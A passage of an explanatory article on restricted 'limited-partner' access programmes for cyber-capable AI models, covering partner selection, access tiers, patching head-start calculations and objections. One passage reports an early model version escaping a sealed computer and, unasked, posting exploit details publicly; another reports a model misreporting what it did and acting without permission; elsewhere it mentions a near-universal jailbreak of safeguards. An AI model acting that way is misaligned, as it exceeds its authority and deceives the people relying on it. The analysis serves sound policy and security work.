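# Limited-partner programmes for dangerous AI models: choosing partners, data terms and safeguards

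## What a limited-partner programme is and which ones exist

In a limited-partner programme, an AI developer gives selected outside organisations, called partners, access to a model it considers too dangerous to offer to everyone. Partners get the model under special terms and use it on their own work, which in the programmes that exist so far is mostly computer security. For example, a bank or a water company has the model search its own software for flaws, then repairs them before attackers get a model that finds flaws equally well. The main benefit of such a programme is this head start, the time defenders have with a capability before attackers can get it.

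Project Glasswing has the fullest public record of these programmes. The American developer Anthropic began it in April 2026 and merged it into its larger Cyber Verification Program in October. OpenAI and Google ran similar programmes that year. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy the leading laboratories were converging on.

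### Flaws, exploits and filters

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something the program's makers never meant to allow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that opened the programme, gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. For 27 years it had contained a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, and a patch is a repair for any vulnerability.

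An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model chained several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Defenders also write exploits, because a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report how, could hardly work without them.

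The ability to find and exploit flaws is therefore dual-use, meaning that it helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer who wants to fix the code might type that, but so might a thief who has copied it.

A developer can limit misuse by screening requests or by checking who makes them. The usual screening tool is a safety classifier, an automated check separate from the main model that flags or blocks forbidden kinds of request. Developers also train the main model itself to refuse. With either method, a screen strict enough to stop a thief will often also stop a legitimate programmer. All the programmes below check the person instead.

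### Mythos and Fable

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic launched both on 9 June 2026, Fable for general sale and Mythos for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request or attempt, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic said this affected under 5 per cent of sessions.

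Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, though which safeguards are lifted depends on the user. Anthropic planned to give some biologists access without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on.

Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, had no public counterpart. When Anthropic announced it in April, the company said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because it had not yet built strong enough safeguards. Each later version of Mythos (5, 5.1 and 5.2) has had a public counterpart, Fable, with the same version number.

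OpenAI instead gives its partners a model with extra training. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of the general model GPT-5.4 that refuses less and can do new things, such as examining a compiled program without its source code. Google's first restricted security model was also a specially trained variant, in that case of a small and cheap general model (Popa and Flynn, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI and Google partners thus receive a specialised model that the public cannot buy in any form, whereas Anthropic partners receive the public model with some filters removed. Anyone who defeated Fable's cybersecurity filters would therefore have roughly what an Anthropic partner has.

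### Four arrangements that resemble it

Fable is an example of general release with safeguards. Anyone with a paid account can use it, and protection against misuse depends mainly on classifiers. In a limited-partner programme, protection depends first on who is given access, so the developer can relax the classifiers.

Evaluator access differs from partnership, though people describe both as "testing". A partner uses the model to find flaws in its own software, while an evaluator tests the model itself. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, for instance, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two other outside testers, Frontier Design and METR, examined the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. AISI had also tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic reported that, in a brief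 testing window, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. That finding helps Anthropic and the public judge Fable, but it doesn't fix the software in a British hospital. A public agency may want either kind of access, or both, so a statement that it "is testing" a model doesn't show which it has.

In a verification scheme open to any applicant, the applicant makes the first approach. The developer publishes its conditions, and anyone who meets them can apply. OpenAI defended this approach on 14 April 2026, a week after Glasswing's launch, when it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In practice the two forms overlap, because the highest level of a verification scheme can closely resemble a limited-partner programme that takes applications.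 In the same announcement, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Since October, Anthropic's scheme has accepted applications from individuals at its lowest level, while Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation at its highest level.

Finally, a developer can keep a model internal, so that only its own staff use it. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that it delayed releasing its next model, Astra, after safety tests showed critical hacking ability. An internal model can still help outsiders. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days in operating systems, browsers and other software, and reported flaws to the people who maintain the code. But a developer can freely check only code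 it can obtain. Much of the software in a bank or a power company is private, so the owner needs the model, or at least its output, to find flaws in it.

### Earlier history

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first published only a much smaller version. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In the meantime, it shared the larger versions with a few outside research groups, which studied the model and its possible misuse. Most of that would now be called evaluator access. Toby Shevlane named the general idea in *Structured Access* (2022). He argued that, besides publishing a model or withholding it, developers could keep it on computers they control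 and let others use it, typically through an online service, with limits on who may use it and for what. Once OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full, it could not take the model back. Glasswing's partners, by contrast, used Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and never received a copy.

### Anthropic: from Glasswing to the Cyber Verification Program

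Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments used to measure usage). Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

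Three figures circulate for the size of the first cohort, and they are consistent because each counts a different group. The announcement named twelve organisations. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), three make devices or chips (Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA), and three sell networking or security products (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and Anthropic itself, which leaves eleven outside launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to "over 40" further organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the total to a little over 50. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, refers to "roughly 50 initial partners" because by then the company was calling every organisation with access a partner, whereas in April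 it had used "launch partners" only for the named organisations.

The June post announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. This is consistent with Axios's count a week later of "more than 200 companies and governments". The first cohort included many technology companies, and the new group added organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The total is better treated as the number of organisations admitted than the number using the model, because each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could log in.

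Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June as an upgrade for everyone who had Mythos Preview. It cost less than half as much, and Anthropic rated it comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. The US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend both Mythos and Fable that month, and it later restored them.

On 21 August, Anthropic gave more organisations indirect access to Mythos 5. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company reasoned that the danger is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a finished result such as a patch. It therefore made Mythos 5 available to customers on its Enterprise plans through Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. It also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their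 products. The number of partners therefore no longer showed how many organisations benefited from the model. Direct access remained restricted when Mythos 5.1 came out at the start of September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the new model as still limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

The merger came on 6 October. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for approved security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the new version, which adds Mythos and has three access tiers, each a level of permission that determines which tasks a user may do:

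| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

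Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access. The change was larger for everyone else. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. Six months later, a freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid account could apply, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. The safeguards at that level remain tighter than in the higher tiers.

Mythos 5.2, released with Fable 5.2 on 9 November, is the current version. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* gives the price as $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. The article says organisations get access through the Cyber Verification Program or a parallel programme for life sciences. Help Net Security reports that enterprise customers outside both programmes can still use the model through Claude Security.

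### OpenAI: Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It was mainly a verification scheme. Security workers who proved their identity faced fewer obstacles when using GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's strongest model for security work at the time. Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders.

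When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. That is far more than Glasswing has, but most of these people got existing models with less friction, and only customers in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber. A version for GPT-5.5 followed, first as a preview and then, ITPro reported, in a continued limited release. By then OpenAI had grouped its security models and tools under the name Daybreak, and CyberScoop reported that the company planned to widen access to the most capable of them over time.

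In August OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue, the starting point for most defenders, offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers specially trained security models, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised research on vulnerabilities and exploits.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted Daybreak Red customers on 5 November is the step that best fits the definition of a limited-partner programme. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, so the narrowest stage was to last weeks, whereas Glasswing's had lasted months. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure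 of "thousands" of security professionals for Daybreak as a whole.

### Google: Fairwind and Gemini 4 Argon

Google was the last to announce a programme. Its limited pilot, announced on 21 July, was to give governments and trusted partners Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber inside CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws. The Fairwind Program succeeded the pilot on 2 September, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. It opened with more than 650 partners, about three times as many as Glasswing had in June, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). But that figure covers the whole programme, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that "a set of" the partners have exclusive access to the security models.

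On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful general model, but withheld it from the public. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model went first to a select group of defenders through Fairwind. According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google had designed Argon to refuse requests that could help a cyberattack. Both accounts can be true if the defenders' version has those refusals switched off, which would be the arrangement Anthropic has with Mythos and Fable.

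Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, Google presented the restriction on Argon as one phase of a release. It planned to gather feedback from the first users before offering the model widely. Those users, who were testing both their own systems and the model, had already used it to find a flaw in software that hospitals around the world run.

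## Deciding that a model should go only to selected partners

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, notes that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy sets out how the company will handle risks as its models grow more capable. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe low for the dangers the policy covers, such as help with biological weapons. It held the model back largely because of what the model could do to other people's software.

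### The tests of Mythos Preview

Security researchers often test models with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection, ten times each. The model solved every one every time, so Anthropic no longer finds Cybench informative about its best models. In CyberGym, a harder test, the model receives a general description of a known flaw in a real open-source project and must reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83 per cent with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

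The gap was much wider for exploits. Anthropic took 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and asked its models to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Each model had five attempts at each kind of crash, 250 in all. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). In an earlier form of the experiment, Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test was easier than a real attack because Anthropic left out the browser's sandbox, the layer that confines a hijacked web page. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, though Mythos Preview still beat the older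 models after Anthropic removed those bugs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, so Anthropic's claims aren't the only evidence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit,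 so an attacker who used more might get further.

AISI cautioned that its simulated networks have no human defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The simulation also begins after the attacker has got into the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Other outside testers, whose results Anthropic published, found that the model could not discover any new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox. These limits narrow the claim about what the model can do, but the case for restricting it still holds because attackers can choose weakly defended targets.

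Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial control systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI tested a newer version of the model a month later, and it solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. A developer that relaxes a restriction because a model failed a test may therefore have to restore it within weeks.

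### Two decisions in September 2026

Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to keep hackers from misusing it, Arab News reported. Google measures models against "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. According to the summary of its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the level at which it would significantly help people attempting high-impact cyberattacks. That is a more cautious ground for restriction than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had seen its model write hundreds of working exploits.

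Google would not name a release date for Gemini 4 Argon, and said it would first finish testing the model with US government agencies and a small pool of trusted partners (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is Google's most ambitious AI model yet*). The restriction lasted 13 days, until Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026). That is enough time for a developer to check its safeguards and collect feedback, but hardly enough for a hospital to find the flaws in its software, repair them and install the repairs. The restriction therefore worked as a last trial before release and gave defenders little head start.

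OpenAI's decision that month had a different cause. On 28 September it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had got worse on both counts, and described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up at the first obstacle (Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026)). OpenAI had also just paused the training of its most powerful models because of an incident with another model.

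Choosing partners carefully would not have solved the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was how the model behaved towards well-intentioned users. A bank's security team would have received the same false reports as other users, but about more sensitive systems. Vetting protects against users with bad intentions, so it does address dangers like the hacking ability that led OpenAI to delay the earlier Astra model in August.

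Mythos Preview had some of both problems. When a tester told an early internal version to escape from a sealed computer and send a message, it did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. Anthropic reported that all the severe incidents involved versions from before its most effective training. It gave partners access to the finished model, which it rated its best-behaved so far, even though it thought the model was so capable that it probably carried more risk from misbehaviour than any earlier one.

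Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, by November, many employees at both companies doubted that their strongest unreleased models could be safely released to the public at all. The models had been hard to contain even in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### The head-start argument

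The case for giving a dangerous model to defenders first depends on three conditions: attackers will probably get the same capability soon, defenders can fix a useful number of flaws before then, and the developer can keep the model away from attackers in the meantime. If attackers were never going to catch up, the developer could keep the model to itself. Restricting access would hold back only defenders if attackers already had an equal model.

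Anthropic's argument that attackers would catch up was a forecast. On 2 June 2026 it wrote that it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. At least one rival was already close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI counted it among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured.

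Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download their parameters and run them on a private machine, where no developer can watch or cut off the user. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best ones performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely slowed the testers. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated the gap at 6 to 7 months, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

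An earlier estimate by Lyptus Research gives an idea of how much ability such a gap represents. Lyptus measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. This length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. On that measure, an open model could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

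The claim about defenders is harder to establish, because finding a flaw does not by itself protect anyone. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models find. This can happen quickly, as when the OpenBSD project published its fix for the 27-year-old crash bug on 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic announced Glasswing. But a fix protects only the machines it is installed on, and publishing it also points attackers to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with GLM-5.3 did not need to match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, because the published fixes had already revealed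 them.

To contain Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on its choice of partners. It ran classifiers on their use of the model and sorted suspicious activity into three grades: almost never innocent (building a computer worm), risky (writing exploits) and mostly innocent (looking for flaws). It didn't block any of this activity, because defenders need to do much of the same work as attackers. The classifiers could therefore reveal misuse but not prevent it. If someone stole a copy of the model itself, the head start would end immediately.

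### How long the head start lasts

The head start can be worked out with a subtraction:

margin = G − W − P

G is the time from the model's first restricted release until attackers have an equal one. W is how long a partner waits to be admitted, and P is how long it takes to find flaws, repair them and install the repairs. The partner finishes in time if the margin, G − W − P, is positive.

No single figure for P fits every organisation. Suppose a partner needs one month to find and confirm its flaws, one to write and test repairs, and two to install them everywhere, which makes four months. A company that updates its own cloud service might need only two, and a hospital with old equipment eight. These are assumptions, chosen to show how the sum behaves. For a partner that starts on the first day, the margins in months are:

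| Attackers catch up after | Patching takes 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| 4 months | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 months | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 12 months | 10 | 8 | 4 |

If Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months is right, the partner that needs four months finishes with two or three months to spare, and the hospital finishes too late. The hospital has time to spare only at 12 months, the upper end of Anthropic's forecast.

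A month spent waiting for admission uses up as much of a partner's head start as a month spent patching. If Epoch AI's lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early October and early November 2026. An organisation that joined in the June expansion had already lost about two months of that time, so it would have no head start left if patching took longer than four or five months. Anthropic's forecast gave the June group more time because it ran from 2 June, and even its short end left them six months, until early December.

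The lag might be shorter still. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. It used general benchmarks, and Epoch AI's longer figure is the better guide to security work. If the lag there also shrank to 93 days, the partner that needs four months would finish a month late.

A past lag can also mislead in the other direction. AISI warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make jumps as large as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, the best open-weight model it had tested by July got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

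A programme with a negative margin can still be useful, because the margin is calculated separately for each flaw. A partner that repairs its most dangerous flaws in the first month has prevented attacks that use them, even if the rest take a year. This is a reason to start with the worst flaws and with software that updates itself. For open-source software, there can also be less time than the table suggests. Once a project publishes a repair, the time left is however long an attacker needs to turn that repair into an exploit, which the Firefox experiment suggests may be short.

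### Objections to restricting

The suspicion that restriction is marketing arose on the first day. Willison wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but thought the caution was probably justified in this case. He had looked up the OpenBSD repair and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl, two widely used open-source programs, who said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from mostly junk to good. AISI's results also suggest that the caution was justified, and AISI had no product to sell. Anthropic surely gained attention from its warning, but its motive has no bearing on whether the model can take over a network.

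People who distrust such warnings can point to GPT-2, which OpenAI held back and which turned out to be harmless. The blogger thezvi answers in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI acted out of general caution, without knowing what effects GPT-2 would have, whereas Anthropic was worried about a specific danger.

OpenAI objected to how Anthropic chose who got access to Mythos, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly disparaged Anthropic for limiting the model to select users. TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* reported that on 30 April Altman announced OpenAI's own GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first "to critical cyber defenders". OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users two weeks earlier. Defenders could apply to OpenAI for access, whereas Anthropic had picked its first partners itself. OpenAI's criticism therefore still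 has force against hand-picking partners, but little against restricting access, since OpenAI came to the same conclusion within the month.

Another objection is that the developer lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, which gives it a reason to limit its customers and call it safety. Scarcity may have played some part in April and May, since Mythos Preview was expensive. But Anthropic offered $100 million in credits, enough to buy 800 billion output tokens at the list price, and a company trying to save capacity would be unlikely to give that much away. A shortage of chips also wouldn't explain why the terms confined partners to cybersecurity work. Nor can it explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted after 9 June while selling Fable 5 to everyone, since the two are versions of the same model and there is no obvious reason why one should need more chips than the other.

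The most serious objection is that restriction leaves everyone outside the programme exposed. A week after the launch, POLITICO reporters asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

One reply is that outsiders use the partners' software and get the repairs through ordinary updates. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. General release would also have been worse for most outsiders, because attackers would have had the model on the same day as everyone else. G in the subtraction would then be zero and every margin negative.

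But this reply covers only shared software. A repair to Firefox does not fix the programs an organisation has written for itself. Organisations that install updates slowly may be worse off for a while, because attackers can use each published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced tools. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against keeping a programme small for long than against starting one.

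Some critics accept the restriction but object to who decides on it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO it was deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were making these choices. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra's rollout but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. The calculation above gives that demand some support, because the result depends on estimates of G and P, and a developer choosing its own estimates can justify almost any date.

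### Ending the restriction

A restriction is no longer useful once attackers have an equal model or defenders have installed the important repairs. A developer can justify ending it sooner if it finds a way to sell the model without the dangerous capability. Anthropic took that course with Fable. In April it made wider release depend on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a weaker Opus model. On 2 June, a week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough.

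Such safeguards take more than a week to build, so either they were nearly ready on 2 June or Anthropic settled for less than it had described. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable in only a brief test, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. A stricter standard would require outside testers to spend weeks on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

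Anthropic's solution was to block a great deal. It had said in April that its general-release models would block plainly malicious uses and, in most cases, exploit writing. To defenders, the blocks look broader. The security company Hacktron complained that Fable "outright blocks anything security-related" (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*). Hacktron sells AI security testing, so such blocks affect it more than most customers. It credited Fable with refusing openly, but it was also testing open-weight models as a replacement. Safeguards this broad kept the restriction in place for security work.

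## Choosing the partners

A developer that restricts a model can invite partners or let organisations apply. Anthropic began mainly with invitations and later turned to applications, while OpenAI used both from the start.

Inviting partners is quick, and it lets the developer start with the organisations whose repairs would protect the most people. But the developer can invite only organisations it has thought of, and those it leaves out have no entry criteria to cite in their favour. Taking applications brings in defenders the developer doesn't know, and lets those it rejects argue that they met the criteria. It also attracts impostors, and the checks needed to catch them delay every honest applicant, shortening their head start.

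The number of partners affects how much the developer can expect from its checks. Suppose that one partner in a thousand will misuse its access or let a thief take over its account. The rate is invented, but it shows how the risk grows. If partners behave independently, the chance of at least one such case among n partners is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That comes to about 5 per cent for the 50 or so organisations in Glasswing's first cohort, 18 per cent for the 200 it had admitted by June, and 95 per cent for a scheme with 3,000 members. A developer with 50 partners can reasonably hope that nobody misuses the model, but one with thousands has to expect some misuse and limit the harm any one member can do, which is the purpose of access tiers.

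### Glasswing's invitations

In April Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. It described their systems as "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", meaning the places where an attacker might get in. Because these organisations' fixes reach everyone who installs their updates, a few dozen partners could protect a large share of the world's computers. One group, people who maintain open-source software, could instead apply for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

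In the June expansion, Anthropic gave more weight to how many people an attack would hurt. It wrote that a successful attack on the code of any of the partners could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it would affect more than 100 million people. Many of the roughly 150 new partners, from more than 15 countries, were vendors whose code other organisations run. The group also included public bodies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access.

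Fewer than 20 countries have a hundred million inhabitants, so most national power grids would fall short of that figure unless the damage spread abroad. A regional hospital group would also fall short, however badly it needed help. Anthropic gave no method for the estimate and applied it only to "most" partners, so an organisation left out of the June group couldn't tell whether it had fallen short or Anthropic had never considered it.

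### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

The Cyber Verification Program replaced most of this guesswork with published requirements. Defense Access, the lowest of its three tiers, mainly requires proof of identity. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work, and an organisation must also confirm that it has certain security controls. As of December 2026, Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days.

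Helton points out in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that banks make similar checks on new customers. The comparison also shows the limits of the method, because a bank that has seen a customer's passport knows whom to report if the money turns out to be stolen, but not whether the customer is honest.

For Red Team Access, whose users write exploits and attack systems with permission, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant already does such work. A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems in order to test them. The proof depends on who is applying:

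| Applicant | What it must show |
|---|---|
| Company with its own red team | A working security programme, through an annual report, a recognised audit or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old; the team's name, leader and size; advance authorisation of every test; and certified testers, public research or a redacted test report |
| Government red team | The same, without the evidence of a security programme |
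| Testing firm with a recognised credential | One of these in its own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, a recent CVE credit, full membership of the response-team forum FIRST, or an accreditation such as CREST |
| Smaller testing firm without one | Registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two certified testers; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |

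Each CVE number identifies a known flaw in a public catalogue, and a CVE credit names whoever found it. Anthropic prefers evidence that someone other than the applicant can confirm, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

A testing firm can meet the evidence requirement with one recent CVE credit. The credit proves skill, which a criminal group may also have. It also suggests that the firm has let at least one flaw be published instead of selling it to an attacker, but a patient front company could do that once. Certificates and old test reports have the same weakness. Such evidence is useful mainly because faking it takes time and money, so a group that loses its access can't easily return under a new name.

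Specialized Access is for teams that attack critical systems with permission. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives flight operating systems, telecom networks and government administrative networks as examples. Applicants must show they have authority to test such systems and list what they can't do with Red Team Access.

In October Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December the target varied by tier. It is two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has made reviews slower. Specialized Access has no target, because Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier can use it in the meantime, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

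The tier makes a large difference to what the model will do. Help Net Security reports a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, five times each. Without the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. A penetration tester placed in the Defense tier therefore gains very little. These were all attack exercises, so the result doesn't mean that a Defense user analysing malware will be blocked nine times out of ten.

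Every tier lets members do security work on their own code, products and infrastructure, and look for and report flaws independently, for example to earn a bug bounty. Work for customers needs further approval from Anthropic, which distinguishes three arrangements. In a managed service, the member's staff run the model and give the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic takes applications for both and aims to process them in about a week, but it accepts constrained products only with Defense Access. It doesn't yet accept unconstrained products, such as those that let customers write their own prompts.

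### Grounds for refusal

In October Anthropic published five considerations that might leave an organisation without access:

1. **The nature of the work.** Anthropic built the programme for defence, so an organisation whose main business lies elsewhere may not be eligible.
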